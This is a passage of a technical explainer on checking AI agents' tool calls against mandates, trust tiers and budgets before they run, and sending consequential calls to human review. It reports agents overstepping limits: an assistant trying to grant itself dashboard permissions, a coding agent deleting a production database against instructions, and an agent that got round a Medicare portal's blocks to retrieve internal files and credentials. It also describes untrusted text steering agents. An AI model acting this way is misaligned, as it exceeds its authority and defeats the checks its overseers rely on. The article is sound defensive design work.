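# Checking an AI agent's mandate, trust tier and budget before a tool call, and sending consequential calls to human review

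## Background: agents, tool calls and the check between them

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that lets it take actions, such as placing an order, deleting a record or changing an employee's permissions. It acts through tool calls, which are structured requests to run a named function with given arguments. Software outside the model carries out these requests. A gate, which is also software outside the model, checks each tool call before it runs. It can check whether someone has authorised the agent to take the action, how far the agent's operators trust it to act alone, and how much of its budget is left. The gate then lets the call run, refuses it or holds it for a person to review.

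The security principles behind such gates date from the age of time-sharing computers, but the caller is now an agent that chooses its own next step, partly based on text that strangers wrote.

### How a model's output becomes an action

A language model by itself only produces output. To turn it into an agent, a developer runs it inside a host program and gives it the user's request and a list of tool definitions, which state each function's name, what it does and which arguments it takes. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) describes the cycle that follows. The model emits a structured call, the host executes it, and the result goes back to the model and may affect what it does next.

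Suppose the task is to buy a monitor. The model might first emit a call to `search_catalogue`, with the screen size as its argument. The host queries the supplier's system and returns a list with prices. Using that list, the model emits a second call, to `place_order`, with a supplier, an item number, a quantity and a price. No money has moved yet, because the second call is only text until the host sends it to the supplier with the firm's account details.

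Other software can inspect the call in that interval. Surapani and colleagues call it the tool invocation moment, and they argue that each call should be authorised then, rather than under a broad credential issued when the agent starts. Their definition covers harmless reads as well as writes, since permission matters for both even where the consequences differ. They also cite a study of public repositories for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to tools. The study found 177,436 agent tools created between November 2024 and February 2026, a growing share of which act on the world.

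Companies have long given accounts to programs such as nightly backup jobs. A backup job runs the same code against the same disks every night, so whoever sets up its account can predict what the job will do with it. Nobody can do that for an agent, which chooses its calls as it works, based partly on the results of earlier ones. A credential also usually identifies only one of the several parties that may be involved in a call: the user who asked for the task, the model that chose the action, the runtime that holds the credentials and the service that receives the request.

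### Authentication and authorisation

Authentication establishes who is calling, and authorisation determines whether that caller may take the requested action. A system can identify a caller correctly and still make the wrong decision about what that caller may do.

*A verified user doesn't give an AI agent unlimited authority*, a Biometric Update article by the product leader Vivek Vuppala, describes an invented employee named Emily. She has a customer review the next day and asks her company's AI assistant to get her view access to a usage dashboard. Company policy lets her request access, and she confirms that the assistant may submit a single request for viewing rights to that dashboard. She then says that the dashboard's owner is out today and asks the assistant to just give her access. The assistant tries to change the permission directly. In Vuppala's design, the application refuses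 because the call comes from the assistant, which may file requests but not grant them. Emily's sign-in and confirmation are still valid, but they don't give the assistant administrator rights.

Vuppala took the story from a real test. His team was trying out such an assistant when a tester mentioned an absent owner and a deadline. Within seconds, and without being told to, the agent skipped the request it was supposed to file and tried to call the permission endpoint. The change could have gone through if the agent had been using a shared administrator's account, which teams sometimes lend to an agent so that a demonstration works. The log would then have shown a service account making a legitimate-looking grant, but not who had wanted it or whether anyone had approved it.

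Ordinary credentials carry only coarse authorisation. OAuth, a widely used standard for letting one program act on a person's account in another, expresses permissions as "scopes". In an example from Surapani and colleagues, the scope `email.send` shows the mail server that the agent may send mail, but doesn't specify to whom, about what or for which task.

### Least privilege, complete mediation and the confused deputy

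Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 paper, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, describes protection as a wall around each object, with a door in the wall and a guard at the door. It lists eight design principles for such guards. A check on an agent's tool calls relies most on two of them, least privilege and complete mediation.

Least privilege means that every program and every user has only the privileges needed to do the job. Its main purpose is to limit the damage a program can do when it goes wrong. Saltzer and Schroeder add that it leaves investigators fewer programs to audit after a misuse. A purchasing agent does not need the payroll system, so it should not have access to it, however well it has behaved so far.

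Under complete mediation, the system checks every access to every object for authority. This requires a foolproof way of identifying the source of each request. Remembering the result of an earlier check saves time but is risky, because the system will keep applying that result after the authority has changed unless someone updates it. For agents, the principle rules out checking once when a session opens and trusting every later call. It also requires that the agent have no way around the check. An agent that holds the supplier's password, for example, can place orders without being checked. In Vuppala's design, a separate service holds the power to change permissions, and the agent never sees that service's credential.

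In a confused deputy failure, a program with privileges is steered into using them for the wrong party. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* describes the original case, which he calls nearly true. At Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers, a compiler had permission to write files in a system directory so that it could keep statistics on its own use. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output. One user gave the name of the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission to write there, and the debugging output overwrote the billing records.

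Hardy could not find a faulty line of code. The output routine was correct when written and became wrong later, when the compiler received its licence. The compiler ran with both the user's authority and its own, and had no way to specify which it was using for a given write. Patching the rules for opening files only made them more complicated; the last time Hardy wrote them down, they needed fourteen logical operators. His remedy was the capability, an unforgeable token that identifies an object and grants permission to use it. A user who wants output in a file must then give the compiler a capability to write there, and cannot use the compiler's own.

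An agent is in the same position as the compiler. It acts with an operator's credentials on a user's request, after reading emails, web pages and documents that anyone may have written. Surapani and colleagues say that when such text steers the agent, untrusted content borrows the authority of the human at the top of the chain. They recommend treating a model's output as an input to the authorisation decision, never as the decision itself. An agent can also misuse its authority without an attacker, as in Vuppala's test, where an absent colleague and a deadline were enough.

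### Why an instruction in the prompt is not a limit

The easiest way to restrict an agent is to put an instruction in its prompt, such as "do not use the delete tool" or "do not spend more than $500". The model generates its next output from the prompt, the user's request and the results of earlier calls. The instruction makes a forbidden call less likely but doesn't rule it out. If the model outputs the call anyway and nothing else checks it, the host executes it like any other.

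Olivier (2026), in *Policy-driven MCP routing*, likens such an instruction to a sticky note in place of a lock. He repeats an example that Justin Richer gave at the Identiverse conference that year, of a coding agent that deleted a production database after being explicitly told not to touch it. The deletion went through because the agent's credential allowed it. Olivier writes for Cerbos, a company that sells such policy checks, and his claim that an agent will "eventually" get round a request is stronger than a few anecdotes can support. Experiments on how often models ignore written limits are better evidence.

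The case for a gate does not depend on the strong claim, though. Suppose, as an invented example, that an agent has a one-in-a-thousand chance of breaking a written limit on each call, independent of the other calls. Over a thousand calls, the chance of at least one breach is 1 − 0.999<sup>1000</sup>, or about 63%. That risk may be tolerable for a rule about the tone of emails, but it is too high for a rule that protects a database.

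Writing the limits into an agent's prompt is still worthwhile, because the agent will probably propose fewer calls that the gate has to refuse. But a firm cannot rely on the prompt to enforce those limits.

### An agent outside its authority: the Medicare portal, June 2026

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on an Australian government website while researching government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions. Such tasks call for published statistics, according to a company statement relayed in IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026). The agent used an experimental internal model that OpenAI was training and evaluating. The model ran without the full set of safeguards that OpenAI uses in its public products.

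The search led the agent to the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a portal where researchers look up aggregated data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), based on documents tabled in parliament, puts the break-in at around 4 or 5 am on 19 June, Australian time. The portal at first refused some of the agent's requests. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* quotes Prime Minister Anthony Albanese as saying that the agent "found a way around those blocks". The agent ran commands, wrote files and retrieved internal files, credentials and aggregate statistics.

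OpenAI found no evidence that the agent reached patient records, and the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, described the impact as relatively minor. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reported that this could be the first known instance of an AI agent hacking a government website. OpenAI's email to the Australian agency on 10 September reported no evidence of access to credentials, but its later statement lists credentials among the items retrieved.

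OpenAI discovered the episode in a retrospective review and had documented it internally by 12 August, almost two months after the event. It emailed the agency a month later. According to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, the company's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed that the breach might not have come to light without that email.

OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) concedes that its models accessed Australian government sites "in ways they were not authorised to". A gate would not necessarily have stopped them. The task required requests to public websites, so a gate that checked only the tool and the web address might have allowed the improper requests too. To refuse them, it would have had to distinguish a query for published figures from a request that did something else.

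### What the gate consults and what it can decide

The gate checks a mandate, a trust tier and a budget. The mandate comes from the principal, the person or organisation on whose authority the agent acts. It is a verifiable record of what the principal has authorised the agent to do, within what limits and until when. A mandate is current if, at the moment of the call, it is within its validity period, the principal has not revoked it and the agent has not used it up. The trust tier is a level the operator assigns to the agent. It determines which calls the agent may make alone, which need review and which are forbidden. The budget is what the agent has left to spend.

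Passing one of the mandate, trust tier and budget checks does not make up for failing another. An agent with a spotless record and plenty of money left may still lack permission to buy a particular item. The arguments of the call matter as much as its name, because an order for $40 and an order for $4,000 use the same function.

The gate can allow the call to reach the tool, deny it or hold it. If it denies the call, the model gets a refusal instead of a result. Denial is the sensible default. Saltzer and Schroeder recommended that systems grant access only when it is explicitly permitted, because a mistake in such a system tends to block a legitimate user, who complains, while a mistake in a system that lists only what to forbid tends to let someone in and may go unnoticed. A gate that refuses a call when it cannot complete a check is said to fail closed.

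A held call waits until a person approves or rejects it, or until a time limit passes. Holding is meant for consequential calls, where a mistake would be costly, hard to reverse or affect outsiders. The 1975 paper also contains an early version of this idea. Its glossary defines a "prescript" as a rule that makes room for human judgement before access. In one of the paper's examples, an airline does not let its reservation agents print passenger lists, so that a police request for one goes to the right level of management.

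### A purchasing agent

For example, a firm might use an agent to buy office equipment. The agent's mandate lets it order from listed suppliers until 18:00 today, spending up to $500 per order and $900 over the day. The firm has put the agent in its middle trust tier, so it can order refundable goods without approval, but a person must review its other orders. The gate checks each proposed order against the mandate, the tier and what remains of the $900, but not whether the firm needs the item. The outcomes might be as follows.

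| Proposed order from a listed supplier | Outcome | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Refundable chairs, $320, at 10:00, with nothing spent yet | Allow | Within the mandate, the tier and the budget |
| The same chairs at 18:20 | Deny | The mandate ran out at 18:00 |
| A refundable printer, $620, at 10:00 | Deny | Above the $500 limit for one order |
| A refundable monitor, $450, after $480 of earlier orders | Deny | Only $420 of the day's $900 remains |
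| A made-to-measure desk, $320, non-refundable, at 10:00, with nothing spent yet | Hold | The middle tier does not cover non-refundable goods without review |

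## The mandate: what it records and how the gate checks that it is current

A gate can compare an order with the purchasing agent's mandate only if the mandate is in a form that software can check. Several formats exist, but none has become the standard. The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) covers only purchases, while the *Mandate Evidence Specification v1* (2026), a draft from the Assay project, covers any tool call and defines every field. The draft was at revision 1.0.5 in January.

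### The fields of a mandate

Here are Assay's main fields, filled in for the purchasing agent.

| Field | What it records | The purchasing agent's mandate |
|---|---|---|
| Principal | Who granted the authority, and how that person signed in | The office manager, under a random identifier |
| Tools | Name patterns for the functions the agent may call | `search_*` and `place_order` |
| Resources | Path patterns for what those functions may touch | Catalogues and order pages of the listed suppliers |
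| Operation class | The highest class of action allowed: read, write or commit | Commit |
| Maximum value | The most that one transaction may cost | $500 |
| Validity | When the issuer created the mandate, when it starts and when it ends | Today, 09:00 to 18:00 |
| Audience | The application that may accept the mandate | The firm's live purchasing system |
| Issuer | The authority that signs it | The firm's login service |
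| Signature | Proof that the issuer signed exactly these contents | Made with the login service's key |

The principal's identifier must be opaque, so it can't be an email address. A mandate can also include a display name such as "Alice (shopping)", but this is only for people to read, and a gate must not base a decision on it.

The tool patterns are easy to get wrong. In Assay, `search_*` matches `search_catalogue` but not `search.catalogue`, because a single asterisk does not match a dot. In many standard pattern-matching libraries, it does. The draft forbids these libraries because a gate that used one could accept tools the principal never listed.

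The operation class sets the highest level of action a mandate allows. Commit covers financial and irreversible actions, and a mandate for commits also covers writes and reads. If the field is missing, the agent may only read. The gate finds a tool's class by matching its name against lists that the operator keeps. The sample lists in the *Mandate Evidence Specification v1* would miss the purchasing agent's main tool, `place_order`. They class `order_*` as a commit, but a pattern has to match the whole name, so `place_order` matches nothing. For tools on neither list, the gate accepts either kind of mandate that covers them. An operator would do better to treat every unlisted tool as a commit until someone has classified it.

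The draft defines a field for the maximum value, but its verification procedure never compares that value with the price in the call, and its list of errors has no entry for a call that costs too much. Whoever builds the gate has to add that comparison. The draft also has no field for the firm's $900 daily limit, so the gate has to track it separately.

The audience and issuer fields stop a genuine mandate from working in the wrong place. The gate compares both as exact strings. If the audience includes the environment, as the draft suggests, a mandate for the test system fails on the live one.

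None of these fields identifies a particular agent. The audience names an application, so two agents within it could present the same mandate. In Vuppala's dashboard example in Biometric Update, the record of what Emily confirmed does name the agent. AP2 uses a cryptographic key to tie a mandate to an agent.

### Hashing and signing

Without some protection, anyone who handled the mandate on its way to the gate could change $500 to $5,000. A hash function turns a text of any length into a short, fixed-length string, and changing one character produces a completely different string. Assay hashes a mandate's contents and uses the result as the mandate's identifier. The issuer then signs the mandate with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the holder of the private key signed exactly this text.

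Two programs may write the same data with the fields in a different order, which would change the hash. The signer and verifier therefore first put the mandate into one canonical form, with sorted field names and no extra spaces. UCP's *AP2 Mandates Extension*, part of a protocol for online shopping, explains that this matters for mandates in particular because someone may need to check one months later, after several companies' systems have stored it and written it out again.

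A signature shows only that someone used the key, not that a person agreed. Vuppala argues in Biometric Update that a confirmation means nothing if the agent can click the approve button itself. For riskier requests, he wants a confirmation that the agent cannot produce, such as a passkey tap or a biometric check.

### Verification, step by step

Assay's procedure for verifying a mandate has 24 steps, many of them small. The list below condenses them and adds a step that compares the mandate with the call, which the draft covers separately. If any step fails, the gate refuses the call.

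1. Parse the mandate, and reject it if a field name appears twice, because two programs might read different values from it.
2. Check that it has a signature of the expected version, algorithm and document type.
3. Set aside the identifier and signature, hash the rest, and compare the result with the identifier.
4. Put the identifier back, hash again, and compare the result with the second hash, which is stored beside the signature.
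5. Find the signing key on the operator's list of trusted keys and verify the signature with it.
6. Check that the audience is this application and that the operator trusts the issuer.
7. Compare the validity period with the gate's clock.
8. Look for a revocation.
9. Compare the call with the permitted tools, resources, operation class and maximum value, and with the exact transaction if the mandate specifies one.
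10. Check that the mandate has a use left, and record this one.

The identifier and the signature need separate hashes because the signature covers the identifier, which cannot be part of the text from which the issuer computes it.

The *Mandate Evidence Specification v1* lets an operator turn off the signature requirement. An unsigned mandate then passes, and the gate skips steps 3 to 8. This may be tolerable on a developer's laptop, but on a gate that guards real tools it would make the mandate worthless, because the agent could write its own.

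Steps 1 to 4 always give the same result for the same mandate and settings, so a gate can safely cache it. The gate has to repeat the remaining steps, because the operator may have stopped trusting a key since the last call, or the principal may have changed their mind.

### When a mandate is current

A mandate is current if it is within its validity period, has not been revoked, and has not reached its limit on uses. Checking the validity period and revocation depends on clocks, which rarely agree to the second. The limit on uses raises separate problems when several calls arrive together, and these belong in the discussion of budgets.

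Assay allows a tolerance *s* on the validity period, 30 seconds by default. If *t* is the time on the gate's clock, the mandate is within its period when

*start* − *s* ≤ *t* < *end* + *s*.

The purchasing agent's mandate runs from 09:00 to 18:00. With a 30-second tolerance at each end, the gate accepts orders from 08:59:30 until just before 18:00:30. The tolerance allows for differences between the agent's clock and the gate's. Suppose the gate's clock is 20 seconds fast. An order sent at 17:59:50 arrives when the gate's clock reads 18:00:10, so without the tolerance the gate would refuse an order that was sent in time. If the clocks agree, the agent gets an extra 30 seconds at each end.

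The draft is inconsistent here. A later passage on clock error applies the tolerance in the other direction, which would end the mandate at 17:59:30. A gate should use the wider window, because that is the one in the section the draft marks as normative for enforcement.

The gate applies no tolerance to revocation. If the office manager revokes the mandate at 14:00:00, the gate accepts an order at 13:59:59 and refuses one at 14:00:00. Orders from before the cutoff remain valid. The *Mandate Evidence Specification v1* justifies the difference by arguing that revocation is deliberate, so a tolerance would give the agent an unintended grace period.

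Zero tolerance does not get rid of clock error, though. Suppose the gate's clock is ten seconds slow. At 14:00:05 it reads 13:59:55, so the gate treats a revocation it already has on file as not yet in effect and lets an order through. The gate could avoid this by refusing orders as soon as it receives a revocation, unless the principal has deliberately dated the revocation for later.

An Assay mandate doesn't need an end time. Without one, it stays valid until someone revokes it or the agent uses it up, so an operator may want the gate to reject open-ended mandates.

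### What a cached revocation list does to the guarantee

The exact cutoff at 14:00:00 only works if the revocation reaches the gate immediately. In Assay's reference design, the gate checks a database on every call. A firm with gates in several places might prefer to have each gate download a list of revoked mandates every few minutes. Some vendors' formats support published lists. OID4Pay's SD-JWT VC mandate, for example, includes a pointer to a status list and the mandate's position on it.

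Suppose a gate downloads the list every five minutes, most recently at 13:58, and the office manager revokes the mandate at 14:00. The gate's copy doesn't show the revocation until 14:03, so orders at 14:01 and 14:02 go through. In the worst case, the revocation just misses a download, and the agent keeps its authority for the full five minutes plus the time it takes to publish the revocation. If publishing takes a minute, the total is six minutes, twelve times the half-minute that Assay declined to allow.

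If a download fails and the gate keeps using its old copy of the list, it could honour a revoked mandate until the mandate expires. So the list needs a maximum age, after which the gate fails closed. A firm could also use the cached list for catalogue searches and query the live database before every purchase, since a list that is a few minutes out of date matters much less for a search.

One of Assay's design principles is that anyone can verify a mandate offline with only the trusted keys. An offline gate can check the signature, but it cannot check whether the principal revoked the mandate a minute ago. The expiry time is the only limit that still works offline, so short validity periods are the best protection in that situation.

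Revocation notices also need checking, because a forged one would stop an agent against its principal's wishes. By default, Assay requires a signature on notices that concern purchases and other commits.

### Standing authority and authority for one transaction

Assay has two kinds of mandate. An intent mandate gives standing authority and is meant for browsing. In the draft's example, it lets a shopping agent search, list and open product pages any number of times between 09:00 and 17:00. A transaction mandate gives final authority for a purchase. In the example, it covers a single purchase of up to $99.99, lasts five minutes and requires the user's confirmation.

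That transaction mandate also contains a hash of the order. When the user confirms, software records the merchant, the products and quantities, the total and the currency, and hashes the record. When the agent later tries to buy, the gate builds a record of the same fields from the tool call, hashes it and compares the two hashes. If the agent has switched merchants or changed one item to two, the hashes differ and the gate refuses the call, even if the price is under the maximum.

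For this to work, both sides have to write the order exactly the same way. "100" and "100.00" give different hashes, so the draft strips trailing zeros. It also leaves out timestamps, which change with every request. The hash protects only what goes into it. The draft's order record has no delivery address, so the gate would have to check the address some other way.

The purchasing agent's mandate fits neither example. It has to be a transaction mandate because the agent spends money, yet it covers a day of orders that nobody has seen in advance. Assay permits this because the order hash is optional. Without the hash, a "transaction" mandate authorises any purchase within its scope up to the maximum value. To check whether the principal approved a particular order, a gate should therefore look for the hash instead of relying on the label.

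The *Mandate Evidence Specification v1* is also inconsistent about intent mandates. Its overview limits them to reads, but its enforcement rules allow them to cover writes, such as editing a record. The overview's limit is safer.

### Open and closed mandates in AP2

Binding a mandate to one order gives the principal the most control, but the principal has to be there to approve it. AP2 lets a person set the terms beforehand, and each purchase still ends in a record of one exact transaction.

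Google announced the protocol in September 2025. It has since handed the protocol to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body for authentication standards, and published version 0.2 at the same time (The Paypers, *Google donates Agent Payments Protocol to FIDO Alliance*). Eco's *AP2 Agent Payments Protocol Explained* dates that release to April 2026. Version 0.2 still seems to be the latest, since UCP's 25 August version refers to it.

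Version 0.2 of AP2 has two mandates. The Checkout Mandate covers what the agent buys and goes to the merchant, while the Payment Mandate covers how the user pays and goes to the companies that handle the money. Many online descriptions are out of date. *Agents of Commerce*, for instance, describes three separate mandates. FARIGATE, which sells a gate for AP2, lists them as Intent, Cart and Payment.

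AP2's *Agent Authorization* calls a mandate closed when it is tied to one transaction. An open mandate contains constraints that a later closed mandate must meet. If the user is present, they review the finished order and approve the closed mandates directly. They do this on a trusted surface, which is AP2's term for a screen controlled by ordinary code with no language model involved.

If the user is going to be away, they approve open mandates instead. An example in AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* goes roughly like this:

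1. The user approves an open Payment Mandate that allows up to $200, to one named merchant, for one hour. It contains the agent's public key.
2. The agent finds the right sneakers for $199, and the merchant signs the terms of the sale.
3. The agent writes closed mandates for that sale and signs them with its own private key.
4. The merchant and the payment companies each receive the open and closed mandates that concern them. They check that the key in the open mandate matches the agent's signature on the closed one, that no fixed value has changed, and that the closed mandate meets every constraint.

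At $199 the payment passes. At $201 it would fail, however good the signatures were.

An open mandate isn't yet tied to any purchase, so if it didn't include the agent's key, anyone with a copy could spend against it. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* therefore requires the key in every open mandate, and recommends the shortest expiry that still gives the agent time to finish the job.

A mandate may contain a constraint that the merchant's software doesn't recognise, such as a rule about refunds. Under AP2, the merchant must treat an unknown constraint as failed. The agent then gets an error and can respond by bringing the user back to approve the closed mandate in person.

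Some constraints take more work to check than a price limit. Suppose the office manager asks for two monitors, one that can be model X or Y and one that must be X. The agent's cart contains one of each. A simple checker might assign the X to the flexible request, find only a Y left for the strict one, and wrongly reject the cart. AP2 suggests treating this as a maximum-flow problem. Units flow from each request to the products it accepts, and each product can receive only as many units as the cart contains. The cart passes if the largest possible flow equals both the total requested and the total in the cart. Here all three numbers are two. If the agent adds a cable, the cart total rises to three while the flow stays at two, so the cart fails.

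AP2 leaves the checking to merchants and payment companies, but a firm's own gate can run the same comparison before an order goes out. This is useful because AP2 relies on the agent not to close the same open mandate twice. The agent must not present the mandate again until it has received a rejection. But the same document describes the agent as a potential attacker, so the limit on reuse is only dependable if something outside the agent counts the uses.

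### Passing authority to a sub-agent

Agents often delegate parts of a job to other agents, and authority should only narrow as it passes down. The purchasing agent might ask one sub-agent to compare monitors and another to order the chairs. The first needs `search_*`, read access and perhaps two hours. The second needs `place_order`, a single supplier and a limit of, say, $350. Neither should be able to work past 18:00 or buy from a supplier the office manager didn't list, because the purchasing agent can't either.

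A gate could enforce this by comparing each new mandate with its parent, field by field. It may be simpler to check every call against every mandate in the chain. Suppose the chair-ordering agent's mandate mistakenly runs until 19:00. An order at 18:30 is allowed under that mandate but not under the purchasing agent's, so the gate refuses it. If the office manager revokes the original mandate, every mandate below it stops working too.

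This doesn't cover amounts that several agents share. The purchasing agent could give two sub-agents limits of $500 each out of the day's $900. Each limit is below $900, but together they come to $1,000, so the gate still needs to keep a shared total.

Surapani and colleagues describe how authority tends to widen. The main agent gives a sub-agent a shortened version of the task, and the sub-agent calls a tool with a credential that identifies the software it runs on but not the user. A read-only job, such as summarising invoices, can end up with a finance agent that is able to make payments. The payment service receives a valid credential but no record that the user asked only for a summary.

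They point to macaroons, tokens that carry their own restrictions, as one way to prevent this. An agent can derive a narrower token for a sub-agent by adding a time limit or a permitted recipient. But the service that receives the token has to be able to interpret those restrictions, and Surapani and colleagues say the field has no widely adopted vocabulary for them.

Two existing OAuth standards supply parts of a mandate. Token Exchange lets an agent act for a user while still identifying itself, so a service can tell the agent's calls from the user's own. Rich Authorization Requests replace a broad scope with a structured description of one action on one resource, such as viewing a single dashboard. But, as Vuppala notes in Biometric Update, neither standard determines what the user may delegate to the agent. The organisation has to decide that, and the system that receives the call has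 to enforce it.

Combining these parts into a chain of mandates is unfinished work. Version 0.2 of AP2 does not cover delegation between agents, and Assay lists it as a feature for its second version. *Agent Authorization Profile (AAP) for OAuth 2.0* (Cruz, 2026) proposes adding delegation chains and task details to OAuth tokens. Another draft, published by the internet standards body IETF (2026), defines an envelope with separate blocks for the mandate, its constraints and its validity. Both are Internet-Drafts, which anyone may submit, and neither is a standard yet.

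### What a valid mandate cannot show

An order can pass all these checks and still be a mistake. Suppose the office manager wanted chairs for six new employees, but the company cancels the hiring at noon and nobody revokes the mandate. At 15:00 the agent orders refundable chairs for $320. The gate lets the order through because the mandate is current, the supplier is on the list and the price is within the limit. Surapani and colleagues call this authorisation decay, where a permission outlasts the situation that justified it. An expiry time only partly solves the problem, because a task can end or become pointless well before the mandate expires.

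Adding the purpose to the mandate would help a reviewer judge a tool call. It would help the gate less, because ordinary code can't compare a phrase like "chairs for the new employees" with a call. Surapani and colleagues mention a system called PAuth that derives narrow permissions from the wording of a task, but they caution that the wording can be ambiguous.

The mistake can also come before the signature. In AP2, the shopping agent drafts the mandate from its understanding of what the user wants, and the user can correct the draft on the trusted surface if they notice a problem. If a user asks for a chair to go with a standing desk and approves a draft that says "office chair, up to $500", the signed mandate is valid, but the chair may be too low. A more specific mandate would have ruled out that chair, but the user would have needed to know which detail to specify.

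## The trust tier: how an agent gets one and what it permits

Two agents with the same mandate can differ greatly in how often they make mistakes. The trust tier accounts for this, but an operator needs some basis for assigning it. Existing schemes use three kinds of evidence, all called "trust": who owns the agent, how it has behaved, and how carefully someone has checked the code it runs.

### Owner, behaviour and code

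*Before the Tool Call* (Uchibeke, 2026) describes the Open Agent Passport (OAP) as a signed credential that lists an agent's capabilities and limits. The passport also has six assurance levels, which grade how well someone has identified the agent's owner. Uchibeke founded the company that runs the reference version.

| Assurance level | Evidence of identity |
|---|---|
| L0 | The owner's own statement |
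| L1 | A verified email address |
| L2 | A verified GitHub account |
| L3 | A verified internet domain |
| L4KYC | Government-issued identification |
| L4FIN | Financial records, such as bank statements |

An operator can set a minimum level for each kind of action. OAP's sample rules for refunds require L2, so the gate refuses a refund from an agent at L1, whatever the amount. Knowing the owner helps mainly after a mistake, because there is someone to hold responsible, but it does little to prevent one. For example, a bank could pass all these checks and then launch an agent that has never placed an order.

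AWS's *Closing the AI agent trust gap with graduated autonomy* grades agents on their conduct instead, with a score from 0 to 100 and four tiers. Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit, an open-source package of checks for agents, does the same on a scale from 0 to 1,000.

The third kind of evidence concerns skills, which are packages of instructions and scripts that an agent loads to do a particular job. Metere (2026), in *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts*, proposes four verification levels for them:

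- **Unverified.** Nobody has vouched for the skill. A person must approve every irreversible call the agent makes while using it.
- **Declared.** An authorised signer has examined the skill and attests that it does only what its manifest lists. Irreversible calls on that list no longer wait for a person.
- **Tested.** The skill has also passed trial runs with agents instructed to be destructive. Every change to the test files had to match an approved entry in the log, and every such entry had to match a change.
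- **Formal.** A machine-checked proof shows that the skill stays within its list. Metere calls this level aspirational.

A signature alone leaves a skill unverified, because it shows only that someone endorsed the files at some point. Metere cites a 2026 survey in which about 26% of community skills had at least one vulnerability. A tested skill can still go wrong. The trial compares the operation and its target but ignores the content, so a skill that ordered 60 chairs from the right supplier instead of six would pass.

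A high level on one of these scales is little evidence of a high level on the other two. Suppose the firm with the purchasing agent has shown its government ID, and the agent has a clean record of 3,000 catalogue searches but then loads an ordering skill that nobody has examined. We can't tell from the ID or the searches whether the skill's script gets quantities right. Even if the skill had been carefully tested, the model could still choose the wrong supplier.

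The gate should therefore store the three levels separately and require a minimum for each. Microsoft's *Trust Score Calibration Guide* combines two of them, identity and behaviour, in one score. Its formula gives 35% of the weight to compliance with policy, 25% each to completed tasks and the absence of anomalies, and 15% to identity. A new agent starts at 600 if it has a verified human sponsor and at 450 if it has no sponsor. Under the guide's moderate settings, writing data requires 500, so the sponsor alone determines whether an agent with no record may write data. Hood's *AGTP Trust and Verification Specification* (2026) keeps the two separate, with a tier for identity and a score for behaviour.

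### Calculating a score, and why safety needs its own floor

AWS computes its score from five measures over the agent's last 50 actions. The right-hand columns below show an invented agent.

| Measure | What it covers | Weight | Agent's result | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Correct completion of tasks | 25% | 95 | 23.75 |
| Safety | Respect for limits, use of permitted tools only, detection of hostile content | 20% | 40 | 8.00 |
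| Consistency | Predictable use of tools | 20% | 92 | 18.40 |
| Compliance | Reasoning before acting, respect for guardrails | 20% | 90 | 18.00 |
| Efficiency | Few needless retries, little waste | 15% | 94 | 14.10 |
| **Total** | | | | **82.25** |

The agent's score of 82 puts it in the tier AWS calls "trusted", which runs from 71 to 90, even though its safety result is 40. An agent with a safety result of zero and perfect results elsewhere would score 80 and be in the same tier. With a safety result of 55, it would score 80 + 0.2 × 55 = 91, the minimum for the top tier.

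AWS therefore also uses a safety floor. An agent whose safety measure falls below it loses its tier, whatever its total. With a floor of 70, for example, the agent in the table would move down at once. AWS doesn't publish a value for the floor, so each operator has to choose one.

Human reviewers also limit an agent's safety score. If they reject 30% of its proposed actions, the score can't exceed 70. The rejection rate becomes a weaker signal as the agent moves up the tiers, because reviewers see fewer of its actions and eventually see none before the actions run.

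A floor on an average can also miss a single serious violation. If the safety measure were the share of actions that stayed within limits, one violation in 50 would leave it at 98%. *Agent Governance Toolkit* (mosiddi, 2026) describes a stricter limit in Microsoft's toolkit, which automatically restricts an agent once more than 1% of its actions violate policy. One violation in 50, or 2%, would exceed that limit. An operator could go further and revoke an agent's tier the first time it does anything on a short list, such as trying to change its own permissions.

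### What the tiers permit and how agents move between them

| AWS tier | Score | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|
| T1, probation | 0–40 | Read and list, with only two tools visible |
| T2, supervised | 41–70 | Also write, but a person approves high-risk calls |
| T3, trusted | 71–90 | Execute and modify, with anomalies flagged for review |
| T4, autonomous | 91–100 | Everything, with an audit afterwards |

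The purchasing agent's middle tier is closest to T2, since it orders refundable goods alone and needs approval for the rest.

In AWS's design, a policy engine outside the agent enforces the tier. At T1, a rule forbids every tool that writes, executes or deletes, and promoting the agent removes the rule. The engine also leaves forbidden tools off the list that the model receives, so the model is unlikely to call them. It still checks each call, because the model could try to call a tool that isn't on the list.

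Every new agent starts at T1, however well it did in testing. To rise, it must score at least five points above the bottom of the next tier and stay there for 50 actions. Promotion to T3 therefore requires a score of 76, while the demotion threshold is 71. The gap stops an agent whose score hovers around 71 from changing tier every few calls. Since each score covers 50 actions, 50 good scores in a row cover about 99 actions.

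Demotion is immediate when safety falls below the floor or the system detects an attempt to plant instructions in the agent's input. It makes sense for demotion to be faster than promotion, because an agent promoted by mistake can do damage, while a mistaken demotion mostly takes up some of reviewers' time.

An operator should probably add a rule that an agent may rise only one tier at a time and must build a new record at each. Without this rule, an agent could score above 96 for 99 easy reads at T1 and qualify directly for T4.

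*ATEP* (Stone, 2026), an Internet-Draft from an author at the agent marketplace SwarmSync.AI, takes nearly the opposite approach. It promotes agents after 10, 50 and 200 sessions, including failed ones, and never demotes them automatically. An agent that failed its first 50 sessions would still reach the "verified" tier if it had a cryptographic key, and could then fill in login forms. Stone counts failures so that owners can't improve an agent's record by deleting bad sessions, but the draft already forbids deletion. Payments are safer because they require the top tier, and a person must approve promotion to it.

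Even a scheme that penalises failure can reward a poor agent. Microsoft's *Adding Governance and Trust to MCP Servers* adds 10 points for a success and subtracts 20 for a failure. If an agent fails a fraction *p* of its calls, its average change per call is

10(1 − *p*) − 20*p* = 10 − 30*p*,

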